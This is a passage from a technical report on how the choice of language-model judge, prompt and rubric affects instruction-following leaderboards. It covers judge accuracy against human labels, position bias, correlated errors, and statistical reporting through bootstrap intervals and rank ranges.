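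The team concludes that changing the judge often reorders the models. On the task that asked for wild ideas, Claude 4 Sonnet's correlation with the humans was about 0.6 with every prompt, while Gemini's was between 0.27 and 0.34. But the prompt could matter as much as the judge. On the insights task, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.17 with a prompt written by advertising strategists to 0.52 with one adapted from the creativity prompt of EQ-Bench, another language-model benchmark.

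The correlations were low partly because the candidates were so similar. The best model beat the worst in only about 61% of comparisons. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each model had about 460 per task, so its win rate had a typical error of at least 2.3 points. The gap between first and last place in a task was usually no more than about 7 points. The human ranking was therefore uncertain too, and even an excellent judge might not have matched it closely. On general creativity tests, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube, the same three judges ranked the models in broadly similar orders.

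Neither this benchmark nor *Omni-Persona* measures how well models follow instructions, so their correlations do not carry over to an instruction-following leaderboard. The gaps between candidates and the judge's freedom to interpret the task still matter there. Checking whether an answer names the right person is much like checking for a required keyword, while choosing the better campaign idea is closer to grading tone. Rankings based on style constraints therefore probably depend more on the judge than rankings based on keywords or format do.

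A broader test of general preferences found larger reversals. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) used 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models, each with a vote from a human user. Five judges graded every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. If a judge's choice changed with the order, Han and Kim counted the result as a tie. The table compares each judge's ranking with the ranking based on human votes. The last column is calculated from tau, using the 36 possible pairs of the nine models.

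| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Tau with human ranking | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |
| Majority of all five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 4 |

Han and Kim had predicted before seeing the results that the median tau would be above 0.8. It was 0.67. (They had planned to use six judges and dropped one for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.)

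The table also shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed two of the 36 pairs relative to the human votes and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, so the two judges disagree with each other on at least 13 pairs, and the tau between their rankings is at most 0.28.

In some reversals, the vote between the two models was close, so Han and Kim looked at the 23 pairs where the votes clearly favoured one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22. GPT-6 Luna clearly preferred one model in only 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on seven of those, no better than guessing. It also favoured Anthropic's models much more strongly than the voters did, which suggests that its judgments differ systematically from theirs.

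The two smaller, cheaper judges produced the rankings closest to the human ranking. Their preferences therefore resemble those of Chatbot Arena's users, who may reward a pleasant answer that ignores part of the instruction. This agreement doesn't show that the two judges would grade compliance with constraints more accurately than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether more judges help

Averaging several judges removes the errors that differ between them and keeps the errors they share. Suppose each judge typically misjudges the gap between two candidates by e points, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of an average over K judges is then:

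e · √(r + (1 − r)/K)

If e is 2 points and the errors are unrelated, five judges reduce the error to 0.9 points and 20 judges to 0.4. If r is 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 1.5 points and 20 judges to 1.4, and adding more judges would not bring it below 1.4. Averaging therefore helps against self-preference if the judges come from different families, but not against a bias toward polished responses that the whole panel shares.

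Some judges are more lenient than others. If that difference is the same for every candidate, it does not affect the ranking when every judge grades every answer, as in *ComplexIF* and *Hy-MultiTurn*, because each candidate's average includes the same lenient and strict judges.

In Han and Kim's study, the five-judge majority reversed four pairs, fewer than three of the judges did alone but more than either of the best two. An organiser without human labels would not know which two judges were best. Using the majority therefore offers some protection against picking a weak judge such as GPT-6 Luna, though the ranking is less accurate than either of the best two would have given.

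Requiring two judges to agree gave a similar result. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite come from different companies, yet they reached the same conclusion on all 23 clear pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so requiring them to agree caught no errors. Requiring Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna to agree removed most of GPT-6 Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs.

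To test whether judges share errors, Han and Kim used the three cheapest models, each from a different company. On comparisons where all three chose a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The excess could come from mistaken votes rather than a shared bias, because each comparison has only one vote, and competent judges all disagree with a user who picks the worse answer. Combining many votes reduces this problem, and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among the 23 clear pairs.

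Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the team that runs Chatbot Arena, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, so a unanimous panel is weak evidence of what a particular user would prefer.

Weighting the judges, as Xu and colleagues do, reduces the influence of a judge whose choices are close to random, but it can make a shared error worse. If six of ten judges favour polished answers over compliant ones, the estimated scores will partly measure polish. The six will then appear to separate the candidates sharply and get high weights, while the four that check compliance more carefully will get low ones. The intervals would not reveal the problem, because the model assumes that judges' errors are independent given the scores and discriminations. Xu and colleagues leave correlated errors to future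 work.

If the number of comparisons is fixed, a larger panel can produce a worse ranking. Xu and colleagues judged each ranking by how close it was to the one from their full panel and all their data. When they spread a small number of comparisons over more judges, the ranking sometimes moved further from this reference, because each judge supplied too few verdicts to estimate its reliability. With enough comparisons, adding judges brought the ranking closer. The experiment shows how quickly a small panel's ranking approaches the full panel's, but it doesn't test whether the full panel's ranking is correct.

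## IF-RewardBench and the accuracy of judges on constraints

Two judges that agree on a ranking may be making the same mistakes. *IF-RewardBench*, published in March 2026, therefore compares judges' verdicts with human labels for each constraint. It also tests whether a judge can correctly rank several answers to one instruction. The best of its 22 judges came fairly close to human accuracy, but most judges missed many violations.

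### Ordering several answers to one instruction

The benchmark contains 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. The instructions include single requests, longer conversations and conversations with a system message, and some come from SysBench, Multi-IF and FollowBench. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight answers. Two people judged every answer against every constraint and a third checked their work, except where the original benchmark supplied a program for checking.

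One answer counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other satisfies and at least one more. In the museum example, an answer that is in a table and within the word limit beats one that is only in a table. An answer that gets only the formal address right ranks neither above nor below those two, because it satisfies a constraint that they break. IF-RewardBench calls the resulting network a preference graph. Annotators then removed doubtful pairs, such as those where both answers break a constraint but one breaks it less badly. They kept 71.2% of the pairs, leaving 9,145 among 6,011 answers.

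Fourteen general-purpose models marked each answer against a checklist, and the answer's score was the share of constraints it passed. A version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties measures how well these scores match the graph.

| Judge | F1, satisfied constraints | F1, violated constraints | Tau with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
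| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| Median of the 14 models | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The F1 score for violations combines the share of real violations that the judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. If a set of answers has ten violations and the judge reports eight, six of which are real, the two shares are 60% and 75%, and the F1 score is 0.67. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scores about the same.

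Qwen2.5 72B did much worse, which matters because researchers have used it as a judge on both SysBench and FollowBench.

These taus measure how well a judge ranks the answers to a single instruction, so a judge with a tau of 0.4 could still rank candidates well on a leaderboard that averages over hundreds of instructions. Because all the answers to an instruction come from one model, the test cannot detect whether a judge favors its own answers or is more lenient with one candidate than another.

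IF-RewardBench also had judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. The answers picked using Gemini 3 Flash's checklist verdicts satisfied 85.1% of constraints, compared with 80.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. This gap is modest given the judges' taus of 0.572 and 0.094.

### Missed violations

The judges' high F1 scores on satisfied constraints mean little. Humans marked 74.6% of the constraints as satisfied, so a judge that passed everything and found no violations would score roughly 0.85, close to the median judge's score.

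Plain accuracy has the same problem. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked judges to label 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated. Humans had labelled 555 of them satisfied, so a judge that always chose "satisfied" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the 11 judge setups beat that, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. Judges were weakest on the partly satisfied constraints, which they labelled "satisfied" more often than "partly satisfied".

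A judge with high average accuracy can still perform poorly on disputed cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had four strong judges mark answers to instructions from several benchmarks and discarded every constraint on which all four agreed. The four then judged each remaining constraint on its own. If they still disagreed, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the four judges' reasons, and *RubricEval* added the constraint to its hard set if those two agreed.

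On this hard set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.0%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on satisfied and violated constraints, so guessing scores 50%. On instructions with a system message, GPT-4o scored 49.5%. More than a third of those cases came from SysBench, whose official judge is GPT-4o. This result is consistent with GPT-4o's 97.3% agreement with experts on ordinary SysBench constraints, because the hard set contains only cases on which other judges disagreed. But two candidate models that both handle the easy constraints well may differ mainly on these hard cases.

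Other judges did much better on the hard set, including GPT-5.1 with 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro with 83.0%. The highest score was o3's 84.8%, but o3 also helped set the labels. People who checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark agreed with 85.0% of them, so small differences between the top judges may come from errors in the labels. Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when marking one constraint at a time than when marking the whole checklist at once.

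### Which constraints judges misread

Judges in *IF-RewardBench* graded style and situation constraints less well than number and format constraints, and the gap between judges and humans was also largest for style and situation. Situation constraints set a role or a scene, such as answering as an elderly person with confused and fragmented memories. Judges also had more trouble with conditional instructions, such as one to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

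Answers from stronger models were harder to rank, probably because they were better and more alike. Judges may therefore be least reliable at the top of a leaderboard, where the candidates are usually closest.

Judges did particularly badly when the user contradicted the system message. In one example, the system message required a single sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asked for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The system message should take priority, but GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.6 both preferred the answer that obeyed the user. On 50 instructions from a benchmark with many such conflicts, 14 of 16 judges had a negative tau, meaning they tended to rank worse answers above better ones. GLM-4.6 had the lowest tau, at −0.568.

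The judges made these mistakes when comparing whole answers without a checklist. A checklist like SysBench's specifies which of the conflicting instructions should take priority. Without one, candidates could rank higher on a leaderboard for ignoring their system messages.

Judges also did better with checklists on the rest of the benchmark. GLM-4.6's tau was 0.422 with a checklist and 0.270 when it compared answers in pairs, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.395 to 0.288. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the checklist, because the judges also switched from marking single answers to choosing between two. On single-turn instructions, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with pairs. Eight specialised reward models, trained to score or compare answers, reached a tau of at most 0.133 without a checklist.

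### How one kind of error favours a candidate

A judge that makes more errors on one kind of constraint than another can reverse a ranking, even if its error rates are the same for every candidate. Suppose a benchmark has 50 format constraints and 50 style constraints. The judge passes every satisfied constraint, but it also passes 10% of format violations and 50% of style violations.

| Candidate | Format constraints satisfied | Style constraints satisfied | True score | Measured score |
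|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 35 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 81 | 84.5 |
| Y | 45 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 79 | 87.5 |

X is truly two points better than Y, but the judge's scores put Y three points ahead. Most of Y's failures are in style, where the judge misses half of all failures. Across the benchmark, the judge passes 18% of X's violations and 40% of Y's, so its error rate differs between the candidates even though it is not biased toward either.

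The formula from the start of the report shows how large the effect is. If w is a kind of constraint's share of the benchmark, and t, f and p have their earlier meanings but apply to that kind alone, then:

measured gap between X and Y = Σ w · (t − f) · (p for X − p for Y)

The sum is over the kinds of constraint. Here t − f is 0.9 for format and 0.5 for style, so a difference in style counts only slightly more than half as much as an equal difference in format. If a judge guesses on style, its t − f is zero and differences in style do not affect the ranking, even though the benchmark is meant to measure them.

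SysBench may be an example of this. GPT-4o's largest lead over GPT-4-Turbo on SysBench was on role constraints, which *IF-RewardBench* would class as situation constraints. If the judge grades role constraints poorly, that lead is weaker evidence of a difference between the two models than their score difference on format constraints.

### Replacing a judge with a newer version

Organisers may replace a judge because its provider retires it, or because they expect a newer model to judge better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tests this expectation. It compares four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, and uses two other models as reference judges.

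| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

Each number is the share of the judge's verdicts that were correct. In the first three datasets the judge chooses between two answers, and in Judge's Verdict it grades technical answers on three levels. No judge led on every dataset, so the best replacement depends on the judge's task in the leaderboard. LLMBar is the most relevant dataset for instruction following, because only one answer in each of its pairs follows the instruction.

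On LLMBar, Qwen3's score rose from 0.463 at 1.7B, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.617 at 4B. Later steps in size brought smaller and less regular gains. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 0.022 on the datasets with answer pairs, and no difference was statistically significant. After correction for the number of tests, only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a reliable change, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. A difference of one or two points would be hard to detect with a few hundred pairs, so the audit does not show that the MiniMax releases are equally good.

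When the answers swapped places, the smallest Qwen3 changed 32.0% of its LLMBar verdicts. The MiniMax models changed fewer, but M2.7, the newest release, still changed 14.7%, the most of the four MiniMax models. Yang and colleagues also measured the bias caused by adding a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers. Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.547 and the MiniMax models about 0.13, so padding still had some influence, even though Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench.

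Upgrading the judge can reorder a leaderboard even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. Two judges that are each right on 85% of pairs may disagree on as many as 30% of them, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. The new judge's mistakes might affect different candidates, which would change the ranking without making it more accurate. The audit didn't rank any candidates, so it didn't measure how often this happens.

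In some cases, models rank similarly even when the judge changes. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), which tests whether models follow general constraints without simply copying them, reports almost the same results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. GPT-5 Nano was stricter than both but ranked the candidates similarly.

A new model graded by a stricter judge may rank several places too low unless the organisers also regrade every other model's stored answers with that judge.

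### Judges also change places

A judge's good result on one test does not reliably predict a good result on another. In the June 2026 study that found little length bias, Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on three datasets by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the reference verdicts, corrected for chance. The reference verdicts are human experts' preferences in MT-Bench, objectively correct answers in JudgeBench, and the dataset creators' choices between two answers in RewardBench. The table also shows how often each judge's verdict flipped when the answers swapped places.

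| Judge | Rank, MT-Bench | Rank, JudgeBench | Rank, RewardBench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18 | 19 | 21 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

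Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between two of the datasets, and Llama 3.3 70B fell 15. Some of this movement comes from tiny differences in kappa. On MT-Bench, Llama ranked fifth with 0.465 and MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth with 0.430. On JudgeBench, MiniMax scored 0.715 and Llama 0.283, a gap too large to dismiss. Llama's verdicts seem to match the preferences of MT-Bench's experts, but it often fails to identify the correct answer. An organiser choosing between the two by their MT-Bench results would have picked Llama.

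Across the 17 judges that took this test, the average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Harder questions probably give a judge less basis for choosing between the answers, so the order of the answers decides more cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, however, flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. All the judges ran with their built-in reasoning switched off or limited, so judges that reason at length might behave differently.

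Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of MT-Bench's human verdicts, but its kappa was only 0.511. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. If a judge agreed by chance one time in three, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie.

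### Consistent and still wrong

A judge can repeat the same error on every rerun because the answer and prompt don't change. For example, if a judge requires a formal address to begin with "Dear Sir or Madam", it will wrongly fail a polite museum answer every time, and its test-retest disagreement will be zero.

Qwen 3 8B, which had near-perfect reliability and a strong position bias on MT-Bench, shows the same pattern on JudgeBench. Its test-retest reliability there was 0.979, the highest of the 17 judges, but its kappa was 0.289, the third lowest of all 21. MiniMax M2.7 was far more accurate, although its test-retest reliability was much lower, at 0.878.

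Swapping the order of the answers is a better test than a plain rerun because it changes something that should not affect the verdict. It still cannot prove that a judge is right, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would pick the same answer in both orders, regardless of the instruction.

A judge can become more accurate but less consistent. In the *MCJudgeBench* tests, Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times at a temperature of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and 14.1% with reasoning. In a separate run at temperature 0, reasoning raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8%.

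Majority voting over repeated runs had mixed results. Five votes raised GLM-4.6's tau on *IF-RewardBench* from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen3 32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296. Voting may add so little because repeated runs tend to make the same errors. Yang and colleagues measured this tendency on LLMBar, where the errors of repeated Qwen3 runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. A correlation of 1 would mean that every run was right or wrong on the same pairs. For the MiniMax models, it was 0.66 to 0.71. Only labels from outside the judge, such as human verdicts or the output of a reliable program, can reveal the errors that all the runs share.

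## What a leaderboard can report about its judge

Organisers cannot remove a leaderboard's dependence on its judge, but they can publish enough for readers to see how large it is.

| What to publish | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|
| Exact judge version, full judge prompt, settings and the rule for extracting verdicts | Whether two published scores are comparable |
| The candidates' answers and the judge's individual verdicts | How another judge would grade the same answers |
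| Repeated runs of the same setup | How much of a change is noise |
| A second judge, from another developer, on every candidate | Which parts of the order depend on the judge model |
| A few alternative rubrics, chosen in advance | Which parts of the order depend on the wording |
| Human labels for each candidate | Whether the judge is easier on some candidates |
| Ranks as ranges or tied groups | Which positions the evidence supports |

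A benchmark's name does not identify the judge. The documentation for the version of Arena-Hard's code that *Behind Aggregate Scores* used lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative for users of OpenAI's service, so an "Arena-Hard score" could come from either. Scores can differ widely between judges. When Ayyagari had several judges score the same MT-Bench answers, the average was 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

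A model name without a date is also ambiguous, because the provider can move it to a new version. Ayyagari used undated names but checked that the server reported the same version throughout. Any organiser can record that version with almost no effort.

Individual verdicts are useful even to someone who never runs a judge. Yorke could rank GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models only because Arena-Hard publishes its verdicts on them. Regrading also requires the instructions and answers, and developers may train on these once they are public. An organiser who keeps the instructions secret can still publish each verdict with an instruction number, which would let outsiders calculate the uncertainty of the ranking but not test a new judge.

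For alternative rubrics, *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends choosing a small set of plausible judge setups in advance and reporting how much each changes the score and the individual outcomes. It also recommends rerunning every setup unchanged, since some are much noisier than others. The advice is meant for people who rely on individual verdicts, but it also suits leaderboards whose candidates have close scores. A similar problem arose in brain imaging, where 70 teams analysed the same data and reached divergent findings. Methodologists have responded to such cases with a similar proposal, that researchers report the results of all defensible analyses instead of just one.

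Ayyagari proposes running each judge at least five times and reporting an interval for the share of verdicts that change between runs. The leaderboard would also show which neighbouring ranks are distinguishable and include results from more than one judge.

Bhat and colleagues recommend stating what the judge should reward and publishing a score for each criterion. They suggest using judges from several companies, reporting how much those judges differ, and combining them by median rank or majority vote. A model that three judges rank first, first and ninth has a median rank of 1, which hides a serious disagreement, so a leaderboard needs to show the spread beside the median. They also advise checking the judges against human ratings from time to time, and they reject judge models as a substitute for expert review. That last conclusion comes from work on marketing ideas and carries less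 weight for constraints such as a word limit.

Human labels are the most expensive item in the table. If a judge passes about 95% of satisfied constraints, estimating that rate to within 2 points takes roughly 460 labels on satisfied constraints. A pooled sample of that size is affordable, but separate samples for ten candidates would take about 4,600 labels, plus more for violated constraints. Labelling only cases where two judges disagree is cheaper, but it misses the errors they share.

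### Testing whether one candidate leads another

A benchmark's instructions are only a sample of those it could have contained, and a different sample might have favoured another candidate. Resampling, which statisticians call the bootstrap, estimates how much a lead depends on the particular instructions. To compare candidates A and B:

1. Have every judge grade the same stored answers from both candidates.
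2. Take one judge's verdicts and subtract B's result from A's on each instruction. With pass/fail verdicts, the difference is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 otherwise.
3. Draw instructions at random until there are as many as in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
4. Average the differences over the instructions drawn.
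5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times, sort the averages, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval for A's lead.
6. Do the same with every other judge's verdicts.
7. Call the order established only if every judge's interval lies entirely on the same side of zero.

Suppose a benchmark has five instructions with differences of 1, 0, 0, −1 and 1, so A leads by 0.2 on average. One draw might contain the first instruction twice and the third, fourth and fifth once each. The differences are then 1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, and A leads by 0.4. Another draw might put B ahead.

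Each draw uses both candidates' results on the same instructions, so an instruction that is hard for both lowers both scores without changing the gap. Checking whether the candidates' separate intervals overlap would ignore this pairing and could miss a real lead.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two judges from different developers grade four candidates on 500 instructions. Judge 1 passes 410 of A's answers and 390 of B's, a lead of 4.0 points for A. Only A passes on 52 instructions and only B on 32. Resampling gives an interval of 0.4 to 7.6 points, so A leads according to Judge 1. Judge 2 is more lenient and passes 435 of A's answers and 430 of B's. Only A passes on 33 instructions and only B on 28. A's lead under Judge 2 is 1.0 point, with an interval from −2.0 to 4.0, so the order of A and B is not established.

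| Pair | Lead and interval, Judge 1 | Lead and interval, Judge 2 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4.0 (0.4 to 7.6) | 1.0 (−2.0 to 4.0) | Not established |
| B over C | 0.8 (−2.8 to 4.4) | 3.4 (0.2 to 6.6) | Not established |
| A over C | 4.8 (1.2 to 8.4) | 4.4 (1.2 to 7.6) | Established |
| C over D | 7.2 (3.2 to 11.2) | 5.6 (2.0 to 9.2) | Established |

A and B also lead D under both judges, by wider margins than C does.

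### Ranks as ranges

The example does not divide neatly into tied groups. B ties with A and with C, but A is ahead of C. Putting A and B in one group would suggest that B is ahead of C, and putting B and C in one group would suggest that A is ahead of B. A range of ranks avoids this problem. A candidate's best possible rank is one more than the number of candidates with an established lead over it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of candidates minus the number it has an established lead over. Readers of the leaderboard would then see this table:

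| Candidate | Pass rate, Judge 1 | Pass rate, Judge 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.0% | 87.0% | 1–2 |
| B | 78.0% | 86.0% | 1–3 |
| C | 77.2% | 82.6% | 2–3 |
| D | 70.0% | 77.0% | 4 |

An order can fail the test for two reasons, and the leaderboard should distinguish them. If an interval includes zero, as with A and B under Judge 2, more instructions might settle the order. If one judge's interval lies entirely above zero and another's entirely below it, the judges disagree. More instructions would only confirm the disagreement, and resolving it would require human labels.

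The procedure needs adjusting for some benchmarks. SysBench's five turns belong to one conversation, and FollowBench's five levels build on one request, so an organiser should draw whole conversations or groups instead of single instructions. When there are repeated runs, Ayyagari picks one at random for each prompt drawn, to imitate a leaderboard that grades every answer once, but a leaderboard that publishes the average of five runs should average them before resampling. Testing all 45 pairs of ten candidates at the 95% level will sometimes show one candidate ahead by chance, so a long leaderboard might use 99% intervals.

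An established order can still be wrong if the judges share a bias, for example toward polished answers. Because the rule requires every judge to agree, a single judge that guesses would also prevent any order from being established, since its intervals would be around zero for all pairs. Organisers should therefore test each judge against human labels before adding it to the panel.

Ayyagari applied a related test to 15 orderings that one might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run with every judge. One of the failures was Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Qwen3 235B on Arena-Hard, which appeared only when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, though the cap on answer length may have contributed. Ayyagari's criterion requires an ordering to hold in every rerun but does not resample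 the prompts, so an ordering could pass and still depend on which prompts the benchmark contains. Ten of the 15 held when each judge had to agree with the ordering in only most of its runs.

### The Eval Factsheets template

A standard form could make such details harder to leave out. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Eval Factsheets*, with 27 questions about who made an evaluation, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. If a language model does the grading, they want the documentation to include the judge model, prompting strategy, temperature, and any measured agreement with other judges or humans.

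Their own example for MT-Bench falls short of this. The card names the judge only as GPT-4, with no version, prompt or temperature. It also contains two claims about reliability that don't match the original paper.

According to the card, Claude-2 agreed with GPT-4 75% of the time. But the Claude judge that Zheng and colleagues tested was Claude-v1, which agreed with GPT-4 on first-turn comparisons 63% of the time counting ties and 94% without them. Their paper does contain a figure of 75%, but it is how often human graders who had disagreed with GPT-4 considered its verdict reasonable after reading its explanation.

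The card also describes MT-Bench as stable across three judge prompts. Zheng and colleagues tested four prompts and measured how often a verdict stayed the same after two similar answers swapped places. With GPT-4 as the judge, this ranged from 51.2% to 66.2%. Excluding the prompt that asked for two numerical scores, the results were within 4 points of one another, which may be what the card refers to. However, GPT-3.5 had written both answers in every pair, so the test could not show whether a ranking of different models was stable.

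Some of the card's other entries seem to describe Chatbot Arena instead of MT-Bench. They mention a continuously updated arena and Elo ratings, which are scores calculated from wins and losses, but MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions.

The template's questions about judges are sensible, but these errors show that a completed form needs checking like any other source. Each reliability figure should come with a link to the table or data behind it, the exact names of both judges, the number of comparisons and the treatment of ties. The gap between 63% and 94% shows how much the treatment of ties alone can change a figure.

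### How much do published evaluations disclose?

Complaints about poor disclosure are easier to find than counts of how often it occurs. Ayyagari writes that almost no papers report confidence intervals for variation in the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* describes the typical practice as one judge call per item with no measure of agreement. Neither study surveyed a sample of papers, so both claims are informed impressions.

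The results tables for InternLM3, GLM-4.5 and Hunyuan-A13B also leave out the judge's name, but three examples are too few to show how common the omission is. A survey would need to sample recent papers and record separately whether each gives the judge's version, prompt, temperature and number of runs, because a paper may disclose one and omit the rest.

Publishing results under several judges is clearly feasible, since *ComplexIF* and *Hy-MultiTurn* both do so for all their candidates.

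### Cost, clutter and choosing the judge afterwards

Cost is an obvious objection to all this. Ayyagari's two pilot studies cost about $33 for some 3,700 judge calls, or just under a cent per call. At that price, grading ten candidates five times each on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts would cost about $220, and adding a second judge at the same price would raise the total to about $450. Judging every pair in both orders would double these figures. Other judges can cost much more. Yorke stopped a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro after 129 prompts because it had exceeded the limits on cost and request rate.

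Ayyagari argues that the extra cost is small compared with the cost of training the candidates. That is true for a company that trains models, but it doesn't help a university group that only evaluates them. A group with little money should probably pay for a second judge before many reruns. In Ayyagari's data, accounting for run-to-run noise as well as the limited set of prompts made at most one more pair of neighbouring models impossible to separate. Adding the other judges removed four of the 12 orderings that had held with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The group should still run each judge twice to measure its noise.

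To avoid confusing readers who want to know which model is best, the main table can show just one score column per judge and a range of ranks, as in the invented example, with the intervals for each pair in a separate file. Someone choosing between A and B, both ranked "1–2", can then decide on price or speed. However, ranges may hide a small but real lead. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many instructions, so some close candidates will remain tied on any benchmark of practical size.

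Organisers can test several judges and publish only the ranking they like. Suppose two candidates are equally good and each of five judges is independently as likely to favour one as the other. An organiser who wants a particular candidate to win would have a 97% chance of finding at least one judge that favours it. Real judges often agree with one another, which lowers that chance, but organisers may still be tempted to look for one.

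If a lead counts only when it holds under every judge, adding a judge can never create a new lead, so the organiser has less incentive to choose judges for their results. But the organiser could still drop a judge that contradicts a favoured result, or add a poor one to erase a rival's lead. They therefore have to name the judges, prompts and decision rule before grading starts, and report every run, including unfinished ones.

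If a run becomes too expensive to finish, the organiser can give the reason and publish the partial results, as *Behind Aggregate Scores* does for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 123 prompts that both Gemini judges completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored GPT-4.1 mini 2.3 points lower than the default judge did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored it 0.1 points higher. The difference could be chance with so few prompts, but if the paper had left out the unfinished run, readers would have seen only the Gemini judge that left the score almost unchanged.
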